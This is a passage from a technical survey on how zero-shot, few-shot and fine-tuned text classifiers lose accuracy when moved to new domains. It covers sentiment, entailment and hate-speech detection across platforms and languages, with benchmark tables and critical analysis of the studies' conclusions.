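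With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the cutoff. The model now answers "negative" only when that label's probability is above 0.75, instead of 0.50. This can help a model that ranks reviews sensibly but has the wrong cutoff, though not one that gives positive and negative reviews similar probabilities.

The correction also assumes that a domain's typical words shouldn't favour any label. That is reasonable for horror reviews, but in letters to a complaints department, words such as "refund" and "broken" point towards "complaint" because most of the letters are complaints. Dividing by that average would discard good evidence about the base rate.

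The correction also does not adjust for how many of the misleading words a text contains, so it is the same for a review that mentions blood once as for one that describes every murder.

### Scores on 22 datasets

Aarab's benchmark, BTZSC, covers all four kinds of zero-shot classifier. The average macro F1 of the best model of each kind ranged from 0.60 (entailment) to 0.72 (reranker). An earlier IBM study, *Zero-shot Topical Text Classification with LLMs* (2023), covered 23 datasets, but only for topic classification with prompted models.

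Every model in BTZSC used the same label sentences, and Aarab did not tune them for any model. This keeps the comparison fair, but some models may have scored lower because the wording didn't suit them. Ma and colleagues tested three entailment models on SST-2, and a change of wording raised each model's score by about 11 points.

Only four of the eleven datasets in BTZSC's "topic" group are about topics in the ordinary sense. Five contain toxic or offensive comments, one is about sexism, and one is about whether summaries are factually consistent with their articles. The table shows macro F1 for the best model of each kind on the six datasets about abuse, with the average for the four topic datasets at the end. The first two columns cover social media posts, and the next four cover comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.

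| Model | Offensive | Sexist | Insult | Obscene | Threat | Any toxicity | Average, abuse | Average, four topic datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B (2025) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-Nemo, prompted (2024) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| GTE-large, embedding (2024) | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
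| DeBERTa-v3-large, entailment | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

The separate averages don't support Aarab's conclusion that language models are particularly good at topic classification. Mistral-Nemo led the "topic" group because of its results on abuse. On news, political speeches, party manifestos and Yahoo questions, it did no better than the embedding model and worse than the reranker.

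All four models detected obscenity better than threats. This may be partly because obscene comments usually contain obscene words, while a threat can consist entirely of ordinary ones. Another reason is that threats are rare. The reranker's precision in detecting threats, averaged over the threat and harmless classes, was 0.58. Its precision for the harmless class must have been close to 1, because there were so few threats to miss. Its precision for threats was therefore only about 0.16, meaning that roughly five out of six comments it flagged as threats were harmless. The same calculation gives Mistral-Nemo a precision of about 0.54 for threats.

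Good results on one collection of toxic comments may not carry over to another. To check that the models ranked similarly on a different benchmark, Aarab also ran them on eight of its datasets, including ToxicConversations. Mistral-Nemo's macro F1 was 0.49 on ToxicConversations, compared with 0.85 for detecting any toxicity in Wikipedia comments. Its precision and recall imply that it gave about nine in ten of the ToxicConversations comments the same label, although the two classes were equally common. GTE-large scored 0.81, almost the same as on Wikipedia.

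A change in vocabulary could explain Mistral-Nemo's drop, but so could a different definition of toxicity or a label sentence that fit this dataset poorly. Correcting for the model's bias toward one label would be an easy way to check whether the cutoff was the main problem.

### Why the scores vary so much

The best reranker's scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the 22 datasets. The datasets differ in much more than vocabulary, so this spread is not a reliable measure of how badly the model copes with new domains.

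The number of classes has a large effect on scores. With equally common classes, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 for two classes and 0.02 for 56. The reranker scored 0.98 on Yelp reviews, which have two classes, and 0.33 on party manifestos, which have 56 policy categories. Most of that gap may come from the number of classes rather than from political vocabulary.

Some classes are also easier to tell apart than others. The reranker scored 0.69 on customers' questions to a bank, even though there are 77 classes. A request to freeze a card is probably easier to classify than a sentence from a manifesto that touches on both welfare and the economy.

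Scores can vary widely even when the subject and the labels stay the same. Mistral-Nemo scored 0.95 on film reviews from IMDb and 0.54 on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with both sets labelled positive or negative. The Rotten Tomatoes reviews are much shorter, averaging 26 tokens against 293, but length alone can't explain the result because the reranker scored 0.90 on the same reviews. Contamination might explain some of the gap if Mistral-Nemo saw more of the IMDb reviews in pretraining.

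Aarab measured how much vocabulary the datasets share and found little overlap between different types of task. But for a zero-shot classifier, the overlap between a dataset and the model's training texts matters more, and companies only partly disclose those texts. The benchmark also leaves out the largest models, which might vary less, and covers only English. Isolating the effect of vocabulary would require changing only the domain of the texts while keeping the task and its labels fixed.

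## Measuring the loss over 14,000 changes of domain

In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of changing domain for seven language tasks, keeping each task and its labels fixed and changing only the source of the texts. For sentiment, they used reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines. Training a model on each kind and testing it on the other five gives 30 changes of domain. Across all tasks, models and training set-ups, the total was more than 14,000.

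Calderon and colleagues published the final version in 2024. It covers 12 fine-tuned models with at most 737 million parameters and nine larger prompted language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Within each classification task, all the domains had the same share of each class, so differences in base rate can't explain the losses.

### Source drop and target drop

Most studies compare a classifier's score on a new domain with its score on the domain it came from. The difference is the source drop:

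source drop = source in-domain score − cross-domain score

The target drop compares it with a classifier trained on the new domain:

target drop = target in-domain score − cross-domain score

Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews scores 92 on other book reviews and 80 on airline reviews, while the same kind of model trained on airline reviews scores 83 on airline reviews. The source drop is 12 points (92 minus 80), and the target drop is 3 (83 minus 80). The other nine points are lost because airline reviews are harder to classify even with the right training data. Paying for thousands of labelled airline reviews would therefore recover only about three of the 12 points.

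The source drop can also hide a loss. If a classifier scores 78 on its source domain and 84 on the new domain, but one trained on the new domain would score 91, the source drop is -6, which looks like a gain, while the target drop is 7. Calderon and colleagues found many shifts of this kind.

When every domain serves equally often as source and target, the two drops have the same average, but they can differ a lot on a single shift. In the fine-tuned entailment models, differences in difficulty between domains accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop and only 6% of the variation in the target drop. For sentiment, the shares were 34% and 8%. The gap is partly arithmetic, since the source drop is the target drop plus the difference in difficulty.

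Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled texts from the new domain to train a classifier there, which people who reuse an old classifier usually don't have. The target drop also includes everything a model gains from training in the new domain, such as learning the annotators' habits, so it doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

### How much the fine-tuned models lost

The table shows F1 scores for the two largest fine-tuned models on three of the classification tasks. Aspect-based sentiment is about particular things a reviewer mentions, such as a laptop's battery. The worst drop is the largest drop for any pair of domains.

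| Task | Model | Average in-domain | Average cross-domain | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | RoBERTa-large | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Sentiment | DeBERTa-large | 96.2 | 94.1 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Entailment | RoBERTa-large | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Entailment | DeBERTa-large | 90.4 | 88.9 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | RoBERTa-large | 73.3 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
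| Aspect-based sentiment | DeBERTa-large | 72.0 | 50.2 | 21.8 | 35.5 | 34.5 |

The average drop in ordinary sentiment classification is small, but the drop for a user's particular pair of domains could be larger. Aspect-based sentiment classification had a far larger drop, probably because the words for what people praise or criticise are specific to the domain. For example, a model trained on restaurant reviews has had no labelled examples of opinions about batteries.

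The other four tasks are not text classification in the sense used here. For question answering, where the domains were Wikipedia articles on different subjects, these models lost less than half a point on average. For writing questions, summaries and titles, the average drops were between 0 and 1.3 points, but those scores measure similarity to a reference text and can't be compared with F1.

Calderon and colleagues also tested the effect of different base rates in question answering by letting the share of unanswerable questions vary from 5% to 40% between domains. RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, because moves to easier domains offset moves to harder ones, but its worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points.

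### Whether different words explain the drops

Calderon and colleagues measured how far apart two domains' vocabularies are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word *w* in the two domains, and M(w) is the average of the two shares, then

divergence = ½ Σ P(w) log(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log(Q(w)/M(w))

This measure is zero when both domains use every word equally often, and it grows as their word frequencies diverge. It excludes very common function words and uses the 10,000 most frequent of the remaining words.

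For fine-tuned sentiment models, the target drop tended to be larger when the vocabularies were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation with the source drop was only 0.43. This is the study's clearest sign that vocabulary matters for sentiment. For entailment, the correlation with the target drop was just 0.16.

Larger differences in vocabulary don't always cause larger losses. The question-answering domains were further apart in vocabulary than the sentiment domains (0.30 against 0.23), but the fine-tuned models dropped by an average of only 0.6 points on question answering, compared with 3.5 on sentiment. A model can often find answers about chemistry and history in the same way, but in sentiment classification "sharp" may be praise for a knife and a complaint about a toy.

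Fine-tuning normally adjusts the vectors that a model assigns to words or pieces of words, which may also contribute to the problem. When Calderon and colleagues kept these vectors fixed in RoBERTa-base, its worst target drop on sentiment fell from 19.2 to 13.0, and its average cross-domain score rose by half a point. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes the vectors of words in the training texts but not those of similar words absent from them. On entailment, the average score rose by only 0.2 points, and the worst target drop became slightly larger.

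### Fine-tuned models against few-shot models

For a few-shot classifier, the source domain is the domain of the examples in its prompt. Calderon and colleagues gave each language model an instruction and four examples, either from the same domain as the test text or from another one. To limit costs, they used three domains per task and 200 test texts from each. The table gives F1 with same-domain examples, then with examples from another domain. The bottom row gives the same comparison for training data.

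| Model | Sentiment | Entailment | Aspect-based sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.2 → 94.7 | 87.0 → 86.0 | 51.0 → 47.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 → 92.9 | 72.9 → 71.7 | 52.7 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 94.1 → 93.9 | 56.6 → 56.3 | 51.4 → 48.6 |
| Orca 2 (13B) | 92.6 → 92.3 | 75.7 → 74.4 | 52.6 → 49.2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 83.8 → 80.9 | 49.0 → 45.8 | 49.9 → 43.5 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 95.5 → 91.7 | 91.0 → 89.0 | 74.4 → 47.2 |

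Calderon and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models lead in-domain, while few-shot models "often" lead across domains. On sentiment, the fine-tuned model ranks first in-domain, but across domains it falls behind four of the five few-shot models in the table. On entailment, it stays ahead of all five. A GPT model led across domains on three of the seven tasks (summarisation and the two kinds of sentiment analysis). They also say that fine-tuned models beat all the non-GPT models across domains, but their results put Llama 2 and Orca 2 ahead on both kinds of sentiment analysis.

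How much GPT-3.5 appears to lose when the domain changes depends on which drop is measured. Its worst source drops were 10.0 points on sentiment and 37.0 on aspect-based sentiment, but its worst target drops were 0.0 and 2.4, because nearly all the apparent loss came from moving to harder texts.

GPT-4's half-point loss on sentiment is also much smaller than GPT-4o's loss in the five-shot genre test. The genre prompts didn't name the classes, whereas the sentiment prompts included an instruction stating the task, so misleading examples could do less damage.

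### Testing the few-shot advantage

GPT-4's three-point lead on sentiment is based on 600 texts, which gives a margin of error of almost three points if F1 is treated as an accuracy. The choice of domains also helped the few-shot models, because DeBERTa-large lost 3.8 points on these three sentiment domains but only 2.1 on all six. The airline reviews, which come from a separate dataset, are the source or target in four of the six shifts among the three domains but only ten of the 30 among all six.

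The two groups also differ in model size. Among the fine-tuned models, going from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large reduced the average drop from 3.5 to 3.0 points on sentiment and from 2.6 to 1.5 on entailment, so a larger fine-tuned model might have closed some of the gap. Few-shot accuracy also depends on more than size. NeuralChat, a version of Mistral 7B with further training, scored 92.4 on sentiment across domains, 11.5 points more than Mistral.

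A fairer test would fine-tune and prompt the same model. The BOSS benchmark includes one such case (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*). Used zero-shot, the three-billion-parameter model T5-3B was between 34% and 38% accurate on three unfamiliar sentiment datasets. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, it scored 51%, 51% and 74% on them. Prompting alone evidently doesn't protect against a change of domain, and its advantage depends on a model that is good at following prompts.

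BOSS has one home dataset and three new ones for each of five tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the three classification tasks. For the last column, the prompt includes examples from the home dataset.

| Task | Test texts | Fine-tuned T5 | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews (home) | 90.9 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| | DynaSent, difficult sentences | 47.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
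| | SemEval, tweets | 49.9 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| | SST, film reviews | 75.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (home) | 88.6 | 76.1 | 60.2 |
| | AdvCivil, altered comments | 50.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| | Implicit Hate, tweets | 62.3 | 52.7 | 54.7 |
| | ToxiGen, written by GPT-3 | 65.7 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Entailment | MNLI (home) | 89.4 | 68.8 | 68.1 |
| | ANLI, difficult pairs | 36.2 | 46.8 | 49.5 |
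| | ContractNLI, contracts | 37.1 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| | WANLI, written by GPT-3 | 63.3 | 49.0 | 49.5 |

The fine-tuned model scores higher on all three home datasets, and zero-shot GPT-3.5 scores higher on seven of the nine new ones. This matches the pattern in the other study, but the losses are much larger, mainly because of how Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets. They wanted a hard benchmark, so they trained a T5 model on the home dataset, tested it on the candidates, and gave priority to those where it did worst.

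For sentiment, the T5 model's average source drop was 15.9 points over all six candidate datasets and 33.5 over the three selected. Two of the rejected datasets are easier because they have only two classes, but the selection still clearly affects the average. It also puts fine-tuned T5 at a disadvantage against GPT-3.5, whose failures played no part in choosing the tests. On SST, a set of ordinary film reviews, zero-shot GPT-3.5 led by only 1.9 points.

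Contamination could favour the language models in both studies, since a model that had already seen the test texts would show small drops without being robust. Yuan and colleagues note that it is unclear which datasets are new to such models, because these models were pretrained on huge public collections of text. They recommend testing on texts published after the model's training data ends.

### What to compare a zero-shot classifier with

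A zero-shot classifier uses no labelled examples, so it has no source domain and therefore no source drop. Comparing its scores on two domains mostly shows which domain is harder.

A more useful comparison is with a classifier fine-tuned on the same domain as the test texts. Suppose a zero-shot model scores 90 on book reviews and 79 on airline reviews, and classifiers trained on each domain score 92 and 83. The zero-shot model does 11 points worse on airline reviews, but it trails the classifier trained on that domain by four points, compared with two on book reviews. For someone without labels from the test domain, the realistic alternative to the zero-shot model is a classifier fine-tuned on another domain, so its score is also useful.

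In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons with systems from autumn 2026. The systems labelled social media posts from ten datasets, in five languages, as joy, sadness, anger or fear. The three best zero-shot systems were GPT-6 Luna; an OpenAI service that runs on the same model; and Jev, a closed system built to choose from a list of answers.

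On average, these systems scored about one point of macro F1 below a model fine-tuned on the test dataset, though a gap of four or five points is also consistent with the data. They scored 8 to 15 points above models fine-tuned on a different dataset. On individual datasets, either these systems or fine-tuning won by up to 22 points. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, which has almost 25,000 training texts, while the other datasets have between about 1,300 and 4,300.

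The zero-shot systems' lead of 8 to 15 points probably overstates their advantage within one language. There are 90 ways to train on one of the ten datasets and test on another, and 78 of them also involve a change of language. The fine-tuned score is also an average over all the available training datasets, including poor matches that a sensible user would avoid. Piccolo and colleagues also don't know what the zero-shot systems' training data contained.

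Other recent results depend on the task. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most zero-shot language models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but most lost to fine-tuned models on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) classified records of terrorist attacks. Its best zero-shot model was 65.9% accurate, while the weakest model fine-tuned on records from the same database was 72.9% accurate. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models did worse on Italian medical datasets absent from training than the larger Qwen3-32B did with four examples.

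### Wrong ranking or wrong cutoff

Many classifiers give each text a score and apply a cutoff, usually a probability of 0.5. Accuracy can drop because the scores no longer separate the classes, which is a ranking loss and can require a new classifier. It can drop by the same amount in a threshold loss, where the scores still separate the classes and only the cutoff needs to move.

The invented scores below are the probabilities that two classifiers give for "negative" on ten reviews from a new domain.

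| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Five negative reviews | 0.45, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Five positive reviews | 0.25, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 |
| Accuracy with cutoff 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with best cutoff | 100% | 60% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Classifier A labels everything positive, but it gives every negative review a higher score than every positive one. A few labelled reviews would show that a cutoff of about 0.3 works. No cutoff can fix classifier B, which needs new training data or a different model.

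A change in vocabulary can cause both losses. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier learned a negative weight for "printer" and now has to sort reviews that all mention a printer once. Every score falls by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and lowering the cutoff corrects for the shift. But if the new reviews express praise and complaint in words missing from training, all the scores move towards the classifier's constant term, and the classifier can no longer rank the reviews correctly.

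A change in base rate can cause a pure threshold loss. If the texts within each class stay the same and only the base rate changes from *a* to *b*, the correct odds for a text are

new odds = old odds × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

The multiplier is the same for every text, so their order doesn't change.

BOSS probably contains a large change of this sort. One zero-shot model was 10.6% accurate on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA with examples was 89.7% and 20.2% accurate. Most likely, the first model flagged nearly everything and LLaMA almost nothing, which would mean that about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil is toxic. With those base rates the multiplier is 36, so an AdvCivil comment should count as toxic once a well-calibrated classifier trained on Civil Comments gives it a probability of 0.03. Resetting the cutoff would not fix every error, because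 AdvCivil's comments were altered to fool a classifier. But always answering "toxic" would score about 80% on AdvCivil, the same as GPT-3.5.

Shen and colleagues' detector of machine-written text had both losses on new domains. The usual cutoff was useless there. Even with a reset cutoff, the detector still had a ranking loss, catching fewer machine-written texts than when its training had included those domains.

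Calderon and colleagues report F1 and Yuan and colleagues report accuracy for classification, so neither set of results shows how much of the loss a new cutoff would recover. A cutoff can be moved in the decision systems that Piccolo and colleagues compared, which return a probability for every option, but not in a prompted model that returns only a label. Calibrating the probabilities doesn't necessarily help either, because temperature scaling, a common method that Piccolo and colleagues used, makes them more or less extreme but never changes which label comes first.

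A few labelled texts are enough to set a cutoff only if they include both classes. When 2% of comments are hateful, a random sample of 50 contains one hateful comment on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

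## Hate-speech classifiers moved to new platforms and target groups

Because hateful comments are rare, researchers seldom build a training set from a random sample. If 2% of comments are hateful, finding 1,000 of them means labeling about 50,000 comments. Many researchers instead search for posts that contain insults or the names of frequently targeted groups, or collect posts from places where abuse is common, such as an extremist forum. These methods find plenty of hate speech, but they also affect which harmless words occur alongside it.

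Suppose a researcher searches for insults aimed at migrants in a week when a ferry carrying migrants is in the news. "Harbour" occurs in 60 of the 1,000 abusive posts she collects and in 5 of 1,000 harmless posts from other searches. A naive Bayes classifier would give the word a weight of

ln(0.060 / 0.005) = ln 12 ≈ 2.5

in favour of abuse. A fisherman's complaint about parking at the harbour would then start with 2.5 points against it. A random split wouldn't expose this accidental association, because the test posts come from the same searches.

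A few prolific writers can have a similar effect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wiegand and colleagues that most of the racist tweets in a widely used dataset came from a single author. A classifier trained on those tweets could learn that person's favourite subjects.

The names of groups, such as "Muslim" or "gay", are the most important case. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral names for minority groups were labeled "hate speech". Their reported error rates imply a share of about 59% for all the HateXplain posts they used. The odds of hate are therefore about four times higher in sentences with a group's name (5.7) than overall (1.4). For a classifier trained on this data, the names are valid evidence of hate, but using them that way would cause errors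 on a site where people mostly mention their own religion or sexuality.

Some datasets contain no harmless mentions of target groups. Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026) report in *ToxSyn-PT* that the existing Portuguese datasets label the group only when a text is hostile to it.

### Moving between datasets

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on each of three hate-speech datasets and tested them on the other two and on two more. The training sets were HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech (a large collection with a broad definition of hate), and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The extra test sets were ETHOS, a set of short social media texts, and HateCheck, a suite of sentences written to test for specific weaknesses, such as mistaking criticism of hate speech for hate speech.

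The table gives AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5, on the classifier's own dataset, then the average on the other four.

| Classifier | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.71 | 0.89 → 0.75 |
| Mistral (24B), fine-tuned | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.66 | 0.93 → 0.81 |
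| Mistral (24B), checklist | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 (27B), fine-tuned | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 (27B), checklist | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 |

BERT and RoBERTa did well on the datasets they were trained on and much worse on others. The larger fine-tuned models usually lost less, though some of the new datasets may be easier for them. The target drop, which accounts for how difficult each dataset is, can be calculated for the six moves among the three training datasets. It averages 0.16 for BERT and 0.09 for the larger Gemma, about half as much.

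Mistral scored 0.66 after training on HateXplain, but the training run appears to have failed. It scored 0.52 on HateCheck, close to guessing, while the other fine-tuned language models with at least three billion parameters all scored above 0.90.

### Ten questions in place of one

The checklist in the table replaces the question "is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones:

1. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the text in ten separate prompts. They cover whether the text targets a protected group, is hostile, uses a slur, dehumanises the group, blames it for society's problems, calls for its exclusion, wishes it harm or encourages violence. The last two ask whether the writer endorses the message, as opposed to quoting it or joking, and whether members of the group would reasonably feel attacked.
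2. Each prompt explains its question and gives a few examples, but never asks for a verdict on hate speech.
3. A decision tree turns the ten answers into a score. This is a series of yes-or-no branches, which a program has learned from the labels of the training dataset.

One post about women followed the path "slur, yes; endorsed, yes; threat, no; dehumanising, yes; scapegoating, no" through the decision tree built on Mistral's answers. The post scored 0.60 because 60% of the training texts that ended on the same branch had the label "hate".

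The tree receives only ten yes-or-no answers about each text, not its words, so it can't learn to treat "harbour" as a sign of abuse. But each final branch must hold at least 1% of the training texts, so the tree can give at most 100 different scores. Texts with the same answers get the same score, even if a human annotator could easily tell them apart.

Using the checklist instead of fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the home dataset. For the three models with at least 12 billion parameters, home AUROC was up to 0.09 lower. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, AUROC on HateXplain fell from 0.91 with fine-tuning to 0.63 with the checklist, presumably because the model answered the questions badly. The checklist is also slow, taking about 2.7 seconds per text with Gemma 27B on a single graphics card.

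Girón and colleagues say that the checklist consistently generalises better to other datasets than fine-tuning, but their absolute scores don't support this. Across eight language models and three training datasets, fine-tuning had the higher average score on new datasets in 16 of the 24 cases, including all eight where the training dataset was Measuring Hate Speech. The checklist does better on relative AUROC, which divides the score on a new dataset by the score on the original one. A classifier can therefore do well on this measure by scoring poorly on the original dataset. DeBERTa's training on HateXplain evidently failed, since its AUROC was 0.15 on HateXplain and averaged 0.29 on other datasets, both worse than guessing. Its relative AUROC was still 194%, the highest of all.

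The checklist has a clearer advantage over asking the same language model directly. On HateXplain, Mistral 24B's AUROC was 0.63 with a direct question and 0.80 with the checklist. However, the checklist also used examples in its prompts and a tree trained on other hate-speech datasets, so the improvement may not come from splitting up the question.

Dehumanisation, threats and slurs were the three most influential answers in the decision trees, while whether the text targeted a protected group had little influence. The slur question mattered more with larger models, which Girón and colleagues think recognise more slurs. The question about endorsement does let the tree treat a quoted slur differently from an endorsed one.

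### From insults to polite prejudice

The English datasets all contain a good deal of open abuse. Brito and colleagues tested a larger change by creating ToxSyn-PT, a dataset of 53,274 Portuguese texts written by the language model GPT-4o mini. About half are prejudiced against one of nine minority groups, and most of the others mention the same groups neutrally or positively. Human annotators checked the 5,208 test texts and changed about 6% of the toxicity labels.

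They fine-tuned BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT model, on this dataset and on three social media datasets. The table shows recall for toxic texts. ToxiGen is an English collection of machine-written statements about minorities, which they had translated into Portuguese.

| Trained on | ToLD-BR (Twitter) | HateBR (Instagram) | OLID-BR (social media) | ToxiGen, translated | ToxSyn-PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
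| ToLD-BR | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| HateBR | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| OLID-BR | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ToxSyn-PT | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The model trained on ToLD-BR caught only 10 of the 2,472 toxic texts in ToxSyn-PT. Brito and colleagues say its macro F1 of 0.35 conceals this failure. Even with no false alarms, its F1 would be only about 0.01 for toxic texts and 0.69 for harmless ones, which average 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.50, so readers who know that baseline would notice a problem. The failure is harder to spot in the model trained on OLID-BR, which had a macro F1 of 0.48 on ToxiGen but missed 81% of the toxic texts.

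One likely cause is that toxic texts in ToxSyn-PT often contain no insults. A typical example is a question about whether Muslims' "history of conflicts" complicates their quest for acceptance. The social media datasets have few examples of this kind of writing. Style may also matter, since GPT-4o mini writes differently from Twitter users.

In the other direction, from ToxSyn-PT to ToLD-BR, many of the misses occur because the two datasets define toxicity differently. Every toxic example in ToxSyn-PT targets a minority, and all 3,000 training texts that mention no minority are labelled "non-toxic". A model that labels a crude insult to a referee "non-toxic" is therefore consistent with its training data, but the answer is scored as an error because such insults are labelled toxic in ToLD-BR.

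Recall also depends on the cutoff. The social media models may have scored the prejudiced texts above the harmless ones but still below the cutoff. AUROC would show whether that happened, but Brito and colleagues report only recall and macro F1.

### Ready-made classifiers and written definitions

A platform without its own labelled data can use an existing safety classifier. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, tested two of these, HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, on comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish public figure. She compared them with BERT and HerBERT models that she fine-tuned on 800 posts from BAN-PL, a dataset that includes content removed by moderators of the site Wykop. The table shows macro F1 for separating harmful from harmless texts.

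| Classifier | BAN-PL | Misogyny comments | Misogyny comments, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on BAN-PL | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| HerBERT, trained on BAN-PL | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| HerBERT-Guard, ready-made | 0.75 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Bielik-Guard, ready-made | 0.88 | 0.63 | not tested |

BERT and HerBERT improved by 0.19 and 0.25 after training on the new comments, so the difficulty of the comments can't explain the whole drop. But the improvement may be overstated, because some comments must be in more than one set. The training, validation and test sets add up to 1,041 comments, and the dataset has only 867.

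The two models trained on BAN-PL also made opposite errors. About half the comments were harmful, but judging by the models' scores, BERT flagged about a third and HerBERT about two-thirds. Different vocabulary in the datasets doesn't explain why one model flagged too few comments and the other too many. With only 800 training posts, chance may have had a large effect on what each model learned.

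Gajewska concludes that safety classifiers transfer better than models trained on general harmful content. HerBERT-Guard's result supports this, but Bielik-Guard lost 0.24, not much less than BERT's 0.31. A calculation from their scores shows that both safety classifiers missed at least half of the harmful comments, although most of what they flagged was harmful. With 174 test comments, each accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference between the two could be due to chance.

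Another option is to give a language model a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, so a moderator can change what it flags without retraining. Gajewska tried a simple version, using definitions of misogyny and stereotyping to prompt two Polish language models to label each comment as misogyny, stereotyping or neutral. PLLuM 8x7B was 52% accurate and Bielik 7B 43%. Always answering "neutral" would have scored about 51%, and a HerBERT model fine-tuned on the comments scored 75%.

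These results don't show how well stronger models follow a policy. Given the annotation guidelines, GPT-5.5 agreed with a human expert on 79 of 100 comments, and Grok 4.3 on 73. The test labels came mostly from these two models, with an expert deciding only where they disagreed, so the fine-tuned classifiers learned in part to imitate them. The wording of the definitions may also have caused errors. The guidelines distinguish stereotyping from misogyny by its lack of open hostility, but the prompt for the Polish models omits this distinction.

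### Different words or different rules

Definitions of hate speech also differ in which characteristics they cover. In a comparison by Girón and colleagues, the social network X lists age as a protected characteristic, while the quoted part of the American Library Association's definition lists race, religion, skin colour and sexual identity. A cruel joke about pensioners could therefore be hate speech under X's definition but not under the quoted part of the Association's. Toxicity is broader than either definition because it includes rudeness towards anyone.

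If a hate-speech classifier trained on platform A scores lower on platform B, relabelling some of platform B's texts under platform A's definition of hate speech shows how much of the drop comes from the change in definition.

| Test texts | Labels follow the rules of | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A | A | 0.85 |
| Platform B | A | 0.75 |
| Platform B | B | 0.60 |

Differences between the platforms' texts account for 10 points of the drop, and differences between their labeling rules account for 15. Training on more posts from platform B could reduce the 10-point loss even if the labels followed A's rules. Recovering the other 15 points would require labels or a prompt that follow B's rules. None of the three transfer studies made this comparison, so the drops they report combine both effects.

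The choice of measure also affects how much a change of rules appears to matter. If a new platform has the same idea of hate but removes only the worst cases, a classifier can still rank the texts well and needs only a higher cutoff. AUROC may then hardly change, while F1 falls. This makes the AUROC results from xList-Hate look milder than the Portuguese and Polish results, which depend on a cutoff. A rule that protects different groups can also lower AUROC, because it changes which texts should rank highest.

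Some disagreements are hard to assign to either cause. Girón and colleagues discuss a post that contains a form of a racial slur but is labeled "not hate" in Measuring Hate Speech, which they call a clear annotation error. But the post uses "be" in a way typical of African American English, so the annotators may have read the slur as in-group use. The post took the same path through the checklist as the post about women and scored 0.60.

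### Five commercial services

Many sites buy moderation as a service. They send each comment to a company's API, which scores it for categories such as hate or insult, and they choose the cutoff. Hartmann and colleagues tested five such services with over five million queries between March and August 2024.

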